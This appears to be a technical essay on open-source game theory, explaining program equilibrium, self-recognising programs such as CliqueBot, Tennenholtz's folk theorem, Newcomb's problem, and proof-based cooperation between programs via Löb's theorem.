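# Why open-source game theory gives counterintuitive results when a player's algorithm is visible

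## Games played by programs that read each other

Open-source game theory studies how computer programs behave when each can read the other's source code before acting. Two designers each write a program, and a computer gives each program the other's code, runs both, and treats their outputs as moves in an ordinary game. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, set out the version that most later work builds on. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, extend the idea to human institutions, such as a company that reads another company's bylaws before dealing with it. Their theorems concern pairs of programs that seem certain to defect against each other but cooperate, and pairs that seem cooperative but defect.

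### The base game

A game in normal form consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function that gives each player a number for every combination of actions. A game with two players and two actions each fits in a small table. The table below shows a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher began studying at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

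| | Column cooperates (C) | Column defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates (C)** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects (D)** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Tennenholtz illustrates this table with two programmers instead of two prisoners. Each decides whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open their space, but each would most like to keep their own closed while the other opens theirs.

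A player's action is a best response to the other player's action if no alternative would give a higher payoff. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting gives Row more in both cases, so it is always Row's best response and is said to strictly dominate cooperating. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Column. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the other's. The only one here is (D,D), which gives each player 0, although (C,C) would give each player 2.

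The exact payoffs matter little for this argument. A game is a *Prisoner's Dilemma* if a player scores highest by defecting against a cooperator, second highest when both cooperate, third highest when both defect, and lowest by cooperating with a defector. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), for instance, uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Prisoners in the dilemma would still defect if they could talk, or if one could watch the other choose, though people new to the problem often suppose otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry works through both cases. A promise to cooperate isn't binding, and a player who believes the other's promise gains by breaking their own. If Column moves second, after seeing Row's action, Column will defect whether Row cooperates (3 beats 2) or defects (0 beats −1). Row can foresee this, and so defects at the start. Seeing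 the other player's action therefore changes nothing here, but reading their program can, because a program can settle in advance how its owner will respond to things the other side has not yet done.

### The program game

Tennenholtz traced his idea to John von Neumann's point in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs, or the program itself, can read and compare with other files. Game theory had long used programs as instructions, and the program game also uses them as files.

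The definition needs a little notation, which here follows Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, with small changes. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of programs that the rules allow. For two programs $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in $\Sigma$, write $\mathrm{run}(\pi, \pi')$ for the action that $\pi$ outputs when its input is the source code of $\pi'$. If player 1 submits $\pi_1$ and player 2 submits $\pi_2$, the outcome is the pair of actions

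$$\mathrm{outcome}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \big(\mathrm{run}(\pi_1,\pi_2),\ \mathrm{run}(\pi_2,\pi_1)\big).$$

Each player then receives whatever the base game pays for that pair of actions; call player $i$'s payoff $U_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. This makes a new normal-form game whose "actions" are programs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the new game, that is, a pair $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ such that for every program $\pi$ in $\Sigma$

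$$U_1(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*) \ge U_1(\pi,\pi_2^*) \quad\text{and}\quad U_2(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*) \ge U_2(\pi_1^*,\pi).$$

The definition assumes that $\mathrm{run}(\pi,\pi')$ always exists, but some pairs of rules have no well-defined outcome. Suppose Row adopts the rule "do the same as Column" and Column adopts the rule "do the opposite of Row". No pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both adopt "do the same as the other", then (C,C) and (D,D) both satisfy the rules, and the rules don't determine which one occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) entry uses these examples to show how hard it is to say which conditional strategies are available to players who can see each other's strategies. Programs remove this vagueness because each one either produces an output or runs forever, but the ones that run forever still have to be excluded. Tennenholtz excluded them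 by writing his programs in a small language without loops. Duclaux and colleagues require every program in $\Sigma$ to halt on every other. Critch and colleagues allow any programming language, and their programs halt because each one searches for proofs only up to a fixed length.

The two simplest programs receive the opponent's source code and ignore it. CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D. If player 1 submits CooperateBot and player 2 submits DefectBot, the outcome is (C,D), with payoffs of −1 for player 1 and 3 for player 2. CooperateBot cooperates even though it is plain from DefectBot's two lines of code that it always defects, because nothing in CooperateBot's own code uses that information.

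If $\Sigma$ contains only these two programs, the program game is equivalent to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because choosing a program amounts to choosing an action. Legible code has no effect until some program conditions its action on what it reads. Even when $\Sigma$ contains many programs that do, (DefectBot, DefectBot) is always a program equilibrium. DefectBot outputs D whatever text it receives, so a designer who faces it gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, and no program can get more than 0. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium in plain actions remains an equilibrium when constant programs play those actions.

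Mutual defection remains an equilibrium when players can read each other's code, because a designer who expects to meet DefectBot, which always defects, has no reason to cooperate with it. Programs that respond to the opponent's code add other equilibria. The standard example is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of its own text. Tennenholtz's folk theorem describes the range of payoffs that program equilibria can reach.

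### The assumption that visible code removes

The usual advice to a player who does not know what the other will do is to weigh the possibilities. Let $s$ range over the other player's actions, and let $P(s)$ be the probability the player gives to each. The player should choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

The ordinary consequentialist procedure is to hold beliefs about the other player fixed and compare one's own actions against them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability $p$. Defecting has an expected payoff of $3p$, and cooperating has an expected payoff of $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$. Defecting is better by exactly 1 for every value of $p$, which restates the dominance argument in terms of expected payoffs.

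In the formula, $P(s)$ does not depend on $a$. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explicitly requires the states in a properly set up decision problem to be independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. A student reasons that she should not study for an exam, because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. She is right that studying takes effort in either state, but she forgets that it changes which state she is likely to end up in.

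A player in a program game who argues "whatever the other program does, I do better by defecting" may be wrong to treat the other program's action as fixed. That action is $\mathrm{run}(\pi_2,\pi_1)$, which takes the player's own program $\pi_1$ as input, so rewriting $\pi_1$ to defect may change what $\pi_2$ does. The dominance argument compares two cells in the same column of the payoff table, but when code is visible, the rewrite can move the outcome to the other column.

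A designer can still maximise expected payoff by treating the opponent's *program*, rather than its action, as the unknown state and maximising $\sum_{\pi_2} P(\pi_2)\,U_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. If the two designers write and submit their code separately, without seeing each other's, then $P(\pi_2)$ stays fixed while the designer compares candidates for $\pi_1$, because the submissions are independent even though the actions are not. But the fact that D dominates C in the base game does not show that DefectBot dominates other programs in the program game.

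### Newcomb's problem, where only one side reads

Philosophers were debating a one-sided version of this situation well before Tennenholtz. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, an agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box. The transparent box holds \$1,000, and the opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

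| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| **Take two boxes** | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

In program-game terms, the predictor is a program that takes the agent as input and outputs "fill" or "leave empty". The agent does not read the predictor, or at least does not need to, because the predictor's rule is already public.

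Taking both boxes dominates, because it pays \$1,000 more in each column. But suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. Agents who take one box then find the million 99% of the time and average \$990,000, while agents who take both find it 1% of the time and average \$11,000. With these sums, one-boxers do better on average whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

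Decision theorists have turned the two lines of argument into two definitions of expected utility. Evidential decision theory weights each state by its probability given the act:

$$EU_{\text{evid}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a,s).$$

Causal decision theory, in the version that Robert Stalnaker proposed in a letter of 1972 and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper later developed, weights it by the probability of a conditional, where $a > s$ means "if the agent were to do $a$, then $s$ would obtain":

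$$EU_{\text{caus}}(a) = \sum_s P(a > s)\,u(a,s).$$

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* distinguishes an evidential view, on which an option is worth choosing because of its evidential connections to the possible outcomes, from a causal view, on which the agent's beliefs about its causal connections matter instead. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential formula gives the averages just computed, by which the agent should take one box. The causal formula uses the same probability $q$ that the million is there for both acts, because neither can affect a past forecast. One box is then worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and two boxes are worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$, so on this formula the agent should take both. When the act has no causal influence on the state, the causal formula is the same as the fixed-belief formula from the previous section.

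Neither side has persuaded the other. One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrational people, and that even a one-boxer facing a perfect predictor gives up \$1,000 they could have taken.

The link to the Prisoner's Dilemma is close. David Lewis observed in 1979 that when two players think alike, each of them faces a Newcomb problem, with the other's action in the place of the prediction. Take the payoffs from the first table and suppose that the other player matches one's own choice with probability $r$. The evidential value of cooperating is $2r - (1-r) = 3r - 1$, and that of defecting is $3(1-r)$, so cooperation wins once $r$ exceeds two thirds. The causal value still favours defection by 1, whatever $r$ is, because the players have no contact and neither can influence the other. (Some philosophers, Susan Hurley and José Luis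 Bermúdez among them, argue that the two puzzles differ in important ways.)

Unlike these isolated twins, programs that read each other are causally connected. The computer gives $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ as input, and $\pi_2$ computes its action from it, so a designer who chooses $\pi_1$ causally influences what the opponent does. Causal decision theorists can accept this without changing their theory. Even in Newcomb's problem, they can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box if one gets the chance before the forecast, and deny only that the later act is rational. For a designer choosing a program before any program has read another, the evidential and causal formulas will usually agree. The disagreement returns when the program is running and its opponent has already read it.

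### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Once two programs are written, what they will do against each other is a mathematical question, and their designers' preferences have no bearing on it. The answer is obvious for CooperateBot and DefectBot, but it can be very hard to find for programs that reason about each other. Critch and colleagues published ten open problems together with their theorems. Duclaux and colleagues settled what happens between two of the programs involved only in 2026, although each takes about five lines to write down, excluding the proof search. Critch and colleagues think this question has to come before any question about equilibrium between designers, because it makes little sense to describe designers as being in equilibrium if they cannot foresee the outcome of a single game. That seems right, at least for programs more complicated than CliqueBot. It is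 also why open-source game theory covers more than the theory of program equilibrium.

Program equilibrium is one way to decide which program a designer should submit in the program game, but it is incomplete because a game with several equilibria leaves the designer to guess which one the other designer has in mind. J. V. Howard and Peter Danielson asked a more practical question: what kind of program would do well against a wide variety of opponents, including copies of itself? Both of the simple programs are poor by that standard. DefectBot earns 0 against its own copy, and CooperateBot earns −1 against any program that recognises and exploits it. The standard is vague, though, because a program's score depends on which opponents it meets, and it could meet any program.

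Studying programs avoids a problem that arises with people whose intentions are transparent. A player who visibly intends to cooperate may still defect if defecting has a higher payoff, a problem raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma. Once a program is submitted, its designer has no further move and so cannot go back on the plan.

*How should a program reason while it runs?* This question arises for a program that, unlike CooperateBot, looks for the best action, for example by working out what it would earn from C and from D and then returning the better action. The program's code and input already determine which action it will return, so one of the two figures describes something that will not happen. A claim about what would follow if the program took an action that its code may never take is a counterfactual. The program needs counterfactuals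 in order to choose, but when its opponent has read its code, it is unclear whether only the action should vary, with the opponent's behaviour held fixed, or also everything the opponent has inferred from the code. Functional decision theory, a more recent rival to the causal and evidential theories, varies both.

Arguments about open-source games often confuse these questions. The argument "Both programs are rational, defection dominates, so both will defect" uses a contested view of how a running program should reason to predict what particular code will do, even though that code may contain no such reasoning. A proof that two cooperating programs form an equilibrium shows that neither designer could gain by submitting a different program. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude from such a proof that a program deliberating about its own action, with its opponent's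 code in front of it, would find a reason to cooperate.

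## How a visible program changes the payoff of defecting

The dominance argument for defecting compares a player's two actions while holding the other player's action fixed. A designer can conclude from it that DefectBot is the best program to submit only if the opposing program $\pi_2$ would output the same action after reading DefectBot as after reading $\pi_1$, the program the designer would otherwise submit.

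$$\mathrm{run}(\pi_2,\text{DefectBot}) = \mathrm{run}(\pi_2,\pi_1)$$

The premise is true if $\pi_2$ is CooperateBot or DefectBot, since both ignore their input. If $\pi_2$ uses its input, the premise can be false, and then the argument for defecting fails.

### What CliqueBot does to a defector

Suppose player 2 submits CliqueBot, which outputs C if the opponent's text is identical to its own and D otherwise. If player 1 submits a copy, both programs cooperate and player 1 gets 2. If player 1 submits any other text, CliqueBot defects, and player 1 gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Player 1 can't get 3, because that requires defecting while CliqueBot cooperates, and CliqueBot cooperates only with copies of itself, which also cooperate.

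The same reasoning applies to player 2, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. The next table gives the payoffs when each designer chooses among three programs, with the row player's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

DefectBot still beats CooperateBot in every column, but it never beats CliqueBot and does worse than it in the last column. Even DefectBot's advantage over CooperateBot depends on which programs are in the table. Against a program that cooperates only with CooperateBot's exact text, CooperateBot earns 2 and DefectBot earns 0.

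This is consistent with the theorem that (D,D) is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which applies to a game where each player picks C or D. Defection still dominates in that game. When two CliqueBots both output C, either player would have scored 3 if only their own action had been different. But the designers were choosing program texts, and any text that made one player defect would have made the other player's CliqueBot defect too.

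*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) lists three arguments for defecting: (D,D) is the only equilibrium, defecting has the best worst-case payoff, and defecting dominates. None of these arguments uniquely supports DefectBot in the program game. Mutual cooperation between CliqueBots is also an equilibrium. CliqueBot's worst case is 0, the same as DefectBot's, because it cooperates only with a program that cooperates back. Dominance fails for the reason already given.

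Howard also imagined a small tournament with five defectors and five self-recognising programs, each playing every other entrant once. Mutual defection pays each player 1 and mutual cooperation pays each 2. A defector scores 1 against each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9. A self-recognising program scores 2 against each of its four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

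Howard argues that programs need not be copies of each other to cooperate, in reply to the objection that two copies are really a single player and so face no dilemma. He describes a program that compares only the subroutine each side uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the two programs could differ in everything else. He also says a designer could write two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although neither recognises itself. The objection also fails because players who shared one interest would each count the other's payoff as their own and cooperate unconditionally, whereas CliqueBot cooperates only after a check.

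### How a program can contain its own text

CliqueBot has to know its own text to compare it with its opponent's. Tennenholtz gave his programming language a built-in name for each player's program, so CliqueBot can refer to its own text without storing a complete copy. Storing one seems impossible, because the program would have to be longer than itself. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, points out that the built-in names are only a convenience, since a program can be written to reproduce its own source code (a quine).

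A program can recognize a copy of itself by storing half of its text and computing the rest. In Howard's English version, the algorithm consists of instructions, $A$, followed by $A$ in quotation marks. A reader following the instructions checks that a candidate text begins with the quoted passage and that the remainder is the same passage in quotation marks. Only the algorithm itself passes both checks. Howard's BASIC version has eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen lines that store those instructions as data, and a final END line.

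In the language Python, two lines are enough for a CliqueBot that receives nothing except the opponent's text:

```python
s = 's = {!r}\ndef play(opp): return "C" if opp == s.format(s) else "D"'
def play(opp): return "C" if opp == s.format(s) else "D"
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked by braces. The expression `s.format(s)` fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, which produces the text of both lines. The second line compares the opponent's code with that text. The program never runs the opponent's code or predicts its action, so two CliqueBots always finish.

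### Four versions of one idea

At least four authors described the setting between 1984 and 2004. One of them, Howard, started from Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, so each should choose as if choosing for both. Howard wanted to avoid the questions this raises about free will and backward causation, so he replaced the people with programs and dropped the assumption of rationality. He took the idea of mutual recognition from Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their programs) written on their foreheads.

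As his paper was going to press, Howard learned that R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. According to Oesterheld, Ariel Rubinstein presented the program again in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, as did Tennenholtz in 2004, and both also characterised the payoffs possible in equilibria of this kind. The term "program equilibrium" comes from Tennenholtz's paper. The program has several names, including MIRROR (Howard), IsMeBot and Cooperate with Copies.

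### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The same construction works for other games and other agreements. Tennenholtz's programs can output a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. If a program outputs "C with probability 3/4", the random draw happens only when the game is played.

Let $v_1$ be the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 when player 1 responds as well as possible:

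$$v_1 = \min_{\sigma_2}\,\max_{a_1}\,u_1(a_1,\sigma_2),$$

where $\sigma_2$ ranges over player 2's mixed strategies and $a_1$ over player 1's actions. Define $v_2$ in the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both values are 0, because a player who faces a defector can still get 0 by defecting. A pair of payoffs is *individually rational* if it gives each player at least this minimum, and *feasible* if some pair of independently drawn mixed strategies produces it.

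The theorem, in the form that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give it, is that some program equilibrium achieves a pair of payoffs if and only if the pair is feasible and individually rational. (It assumes rules that exclude programs that never halt.)

The proof for two players is short. Suppose $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ produces the desired payoffs, and let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the strategies with which each player holds the other to the minimum. Both players submit the same text:

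1. If the opponent's text is identical to this one, play $\sigma_1$ as player 1 or $\sigma_2$ as player 2.
2. Otherwise, play $\tau_1$ as player 1 or $\tau_2$ as player 2.

When both players submit it, they play the agreed strategies. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program plays $\tau_2$, and player 1 gets at most $v_1$. The agreement gives player 1 at least that much, so player 1 gains nothing by switching. CliqueBot is the special case in which the agreed action is C and the punishment is D.

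Conversely, no equilibrium can give player 1 an average payoff below $v_1$. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, player 1 has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least that average whatever player 2 does, and a constant program can play it. Tennenholtz's construction also works for more than two players, with the common text listing the strategy each of the other players should use to punish each possible deviator.

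The "folk theorem" is a family of older results about repeated games, in which players sustain cooperation by threatening to punish a defection in later rounds. The payoff conditions in program games are much the same. Players in a repeated game need later rounds to punish a defection because they see it only after it has happened. In a program game, the opponent's program reads the deviating player's code before acting, so the punishment comes in the game's only round.

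### Who draws the lots, and when

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a broader result for two players. Each player submits a "commitment device", which resembles a program and selects an action based on which device the other player chose. The devices themselves cannot randomise, but players can randomise when choosing which device to submit. In Tennenholtz's model, by contrast, programs randomise while they run, and each designer picks a single program without randomising.

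The difference affects which payoffs are possible. One of their examples is a game in which each player fights or relinquishes:

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting dominates, and each player can secure 2. The players would do much better to toss a coin and let the winner fight while the loser relinquishes, which is worth 5 to each on average. Programs that randomise independently can't do this, because sometimes both will fight and sometimes both will relinquish. If each fights with probability $p$, each expects

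$$2p^2 + 10p(1-p) = 10p - 8p^2,$$

and the best value of $p$ is 5/8, which gives 3.125. Kalai and colleagues report this same figure as the limit of Tennenholtz's theorem in a variant of the game, where their own theorem reaches 5.

They reach it with a lottery that both players control. Each device specifies a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices specify the same lottery, they add the two numbers, keep the part after the decimal point, and use it to pick the outcome. For example, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes if the result is below one half, and they do the reverse otherwise. If player 1 draws a number uniformly at random, the result is uniform whatever number player 2 picked, so player 2 cannot bias the lottery. If the devices specify different lotteries, each plays its fallback action, which its owner has drawn at random from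 the punishing strategy.

Drawing lots in advance creates a difficulty in some games, where the punishing player must keep the opponent guessing between two actions. A program of Tennenholtz's type can do that even when its code is public, because the code shows only the odds. But if a device's owner has already made the draw, an opposing device that could read the result might escape the punishment. Kalai and colleagues deal with this by allowing only devices whose action never depends on the opponent's fallback action. Their proof therefore relies on keeping part of each player's commitment from influencing the other side, although they note that more natural sets of devices would also work.

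Their model also lets a player stay out of the arrangement and play an action directly, so that opposing devices can't respond to which action the player chose. Critch and colleagues describe this as letting designers choose whether to make their programs open-source. In Tennenholtz's version, by contrast, a player who submits DefectBot still reveals that program to everyone.

### A lopsided equilibrium

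In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and gives the other player 3. If player 1 cooperates with probability $x$ and player 2 with probability $y$, the expected payoffs are therefore

$$u_1 = 3y - x \quad\text{and}\quad u_2 = 3x - y.$$

If $x = 3/4$ and $y = 1$, player 1 defects a quarter of the time and player 2 always cooperates. Player 1 expects 2.25 and player 2 expects 1.25. Both payoffs are above 0, so Tennenholtz's theorem implies that an equilibrium with these payoffs exists. In it, both players submit the same program. If the opponent's text is identical to its own, the program cooperates with probability 3/4 as player 1 and with certainty as player 2. Otherwise it defects. Player 2 can see in the code that player 1 will sometimes defect, but has no better reply because any other text earns at most 0.

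Player 1 could ask for more by proposing to defect with probability $q$ while player 2 always cooperates. The payoffs are then $2+q$ and $2-3q$ respectively, and the arrangement remains an equilibrium until $q$ reaches two thirds, where player 2's expected payoff falls to zero. Swapping the players' roles gives as many equilibria that favour player 2.

More generally, a pair of cooperation rates $(x,y)$ meets the theorem's conditions whenever $3y \ge x$ and $3x \ge y$. On the unit square of possible pairs, these conditions cut off two triangles, each with an area of one sixth. Every pair in the remaining two thirds is the outcome of some program equilibrium, from mutual defection to full cooperation. The theorem rules out only the arrangements in which a player would do better by always defecting, so it helps very little in predicting which outcome will occur. Requiring efficiency doesn't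 single out one outcome either, because in every arrangement where player 2 always cooperates, neither player can gain unless the other loses.

The designers therefore face a new problem as soon as they consider two texts. We will call the program just described the tilted program.

| | Player 2 submits CliqueBot | Player 2 submits the tilted program |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
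| **Player 1 submits the tilted program** | 0, 0 | 2.25, 1.25 |

Player 1 prefers the tilted program, player 2 prefers CliqueBot, and both prefer either agreement to a mismatch. If each submits the program that favours them, both programs defect and both players get 0. This is an example of the equilibrium selection problem, the task of predicting which equilibrium players will reach. Visible code removes the temptation to defect from an agreement, but the players still have to bargain over which agreement to make.

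Kalai and colleagues compare submitting matching programs to a sale at a property office with a large stock of contracts, where the sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two choosing the same contract without talking, but fairly likely that they would if they could talk, even though nothing they said would be binding. Such talk is useless in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the program game a designer who expects the other to submit the agreed text does best by submitting it too. Talking still doesn't determine which text they will agree on.

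### One added comment

Even designers who want the same outcome can fail to reach it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a copy of CliqueBot with one irrelevant change, such as an added comment. The computer skips comments, which are notes for human readers, so the two programs follow identical instructions. But their texts differ, so each defects against the other and gets a payoff of 0 instead of 2. A CliqueBot written in C++ will likewise defect against one written in Python.

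The result can be worse with a quine. Suppose a designer adds a comment to the end of the second line of the Python program above but doesn't change the first line. The stored template still describes the version without the comment. The edited program therefore cooperates with the original, but the original defects because the edited text doesn't match its template, and the edited program's owner gets −1. The edited program also defects against its own copies. Howard notes that anyone can make a new self-recognising program by inserting extra spaces, provided they change the stored data to match. Even a text editor that adds a line break at the end of the file would stop two copies of the Python program from cooperating.

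Howard saw that many such variants would produce a population divided into types, each cooperating with its own kind and defecting against the rest because of tiny differences. Cooper and colleagues give the example of someone from a different community who writes a slightly different CliqueBot. In both cases the programs defect against each other even though their designers intend the same thing and would accept the same outcome.

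A designer can loosen the test, for instance by stripping out comments and spaces before comparing, but a program in another language still fails. Howard's proposal to compare only the relevant subroutine goes further, but the program must then check that its opponent will use that subroutine and not some other code that defects. Comparing texts cannot, in general, show what the opponent will do.

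Oesterheld compares CliqueBot with four other programs that cooperate with their own copies. Three of them rely on proofs about the opponent, and the fourth runs the opponent's code. CliqueBot defects against all four, and they defect against it. The four cooperate with one another if their numerical parameters are set suitably, even though their code has little in common.

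## How two programs prove that they will cooperate or defect

CliqueBot checks only the text of its opponent's code. A program can instead search for a proof of what that code will do, so an added comment or a different programming language no longer matters.

A formal proof is a text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. The proofs here use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, or an extension of it. Arithmetic can express claims about programs because any text can be encoded as a number, so "this program outputs C when it reads that text" becomes a statement about numbers. Unless otherwise noted, the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

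### Two programs that search for proofs

Critch and colleagues study two programs of this kind, each with a proof budget $k$:

```python
def DUPOC_k(opp):     # defect unless proof of cooperation
    if proof_search(k, "opp(DUPOC_k) == C"):
        return C
    return D

def CUPOD_k(opp):     # cooperate unless proof of defection
    if proof_search(k, "opp(CUPOD_k) == D"):
        return D
    return C
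```

`proof_search` checks every text of up to $k$ characters, in alphabetical order, to see whether it is a valid proof of the statement in quotation marks. There are finitely many such texts, so both programs always halt. Each program refers to its own code the same way CliqueBot does.

The proof-length budget matters even against simple opponents. A proof that DefectBot defects is easy to write but takes more than ten characters, so CUPOD(10) doesn't find one. It cooperates and gets a payoff of −1. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and defects. DUPOC defects against DefectBot whatever its budget, because a sound system can't prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates.

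### Two copies and three wrong guesses

Suppose DUPOC plays against a copy of itself, with $k$ set to a trillion. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Both run the same code on the same input, so DUPOC outputs C only if it first proves that it will itself output C. Similarly, when CUPOD plays against a copy of itself, it outputs D only if it first proves that it will output D.

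Critch and colleagues describe common ways of trying to break the circle. They discuss them for CUPOD, but the same reasoning applies to DUPOC. One is to work down to smaller budgets, much as one solves a repeated game by starting from its last round. This fails because DUPOC(k) looks for proofs about DUPOC(k), not about DUPOC(k−1), so there is no smaller case to start from. A short proof may also exist even if there is no obvious way to find it, so it is a mistake to conclude from the lack of an obvious method that the question is intractable, that no short proof exists, and that both copies therefore defect.

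The programs are deterministic and always halt, so two copies playing each other can have only one outcome. Some people suspect that both outcomes are possible, because the code fits both the story in which the copies find a proof and cooperate and the one in which they find none and defect. Which story is true depends on whether a valid proof of up to a trillion characters exists. That is a fact of arithmetic, and it isn't obvious from the code alone.

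The most common argument is that the search leads to an infinite regress. To prove that the other copy cooperates, DUPOC would have to prove that the other copy proves that DUPOC proves that the other copy proves, and so on. By this reasoning, no such proof could be finite, so the search must fail and both copies must defect.

Critch and colleagues put the DUPOC question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would return D, which is wrong for large $k$. These are round numbers from an informal poll, and the group discussions meant that the answers were not independent.

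The regress argument wrongly assumes that a proof must follow the computation step by step. That would be hopeless, since the computation includes a search through every text allowed as a proof. But a proof can also use general facts about provability and refer to itself. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) gives this as a reason to prefer written arguments to nested simulations, in which each program runs the other and may never finish.

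### Löb's theorem

Write $\vdash\varphi$ if the proof system proves the statement $\varphi$, and let $\Box\varphi$ be the arithmetical statement that $\varphi$ has a proof. The first is a claim about the system, while the second is a sentence that can appear inside its proofs. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box\varphi\to\varphi, \text{ then } \vdash\varphi.$$

The premise of Löb's theorem is stronger than it looks. Anyone who trusts the system believes that every $\varphi$ is true if it is provable, but a consistent system can't prove this about every $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", then $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ means that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves that 0 = 1, so if the system is consistent, it can't prove that it is. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

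We ignore budgets for now and let $E$ be the statement "both programs cooperate". If there is a proof of $E$, then each of the two DUPOCs can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. In symbols, $\Box E\to E$. This implication follows from the programs' code, so the system can prove it, as Löb's theorem requires.

Deriving the conclusion takes three rules about provability:

- *Necessitation:* if $\vdash\varphi$, then $\vdash\Box\varphi$. Checking a proof is a calculation, and the system can reproduce any calculation.
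- *Distributivity:* $\vdash\Box(\varphi\to\psi)\to(\Box\varphi\to\Box\psi)$. Joining a proof of $\varphi\to\psi$ to a proof of $\varphi$ gives a proof of $\psi$.
- *Internal necessitation:* $\vdash\Box\varphi\to\Box\Box\varphi$. The system can prove the necessitation rule about itself.

The proof also requires a self-referential sentence, $\Psi$, that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, the programs cooperate". Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can contain its own text. The derivation goes as follows.

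1. $\vdash\Psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\Psi\to E)$, by the construction of $\Psi$.
2. $\vdash\Box\Psi\to\Box(\Box\Psi\to E)$, from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
3. $\vdash\Box\Psi\to(\Box\Box\Psi\to\Box E)$, from line 2 by distributivity.
4. $\vdash\Box\Psi\to\Box\Box\Psi$, by internal necessitation.
5. $\vdash\Box\Psi\to\Box E$, from lines 3 and 4.
6. $\vdash\Box E\to E$, from the programs' code.
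7. $\vdash\Box\Psi\to E$, from lines 5 and 6.
8. $\vdash\Psi$, because line 7 is exactly what $\Psi$ asserts.
9. $\vdash\Box\Psi$, from line 8 by necessitation.
10. $\vdash E$, from lines 7 and 9.

Only line 6 uses information about the programs. Lines 1 to 5 show that a proof of $\Psi$ could be turned into a proof of cooperation, and the remaining lines use this to prove $\Psi$. There is no regress because $\Psi$ is a finite sentence that refers to its own provability once.

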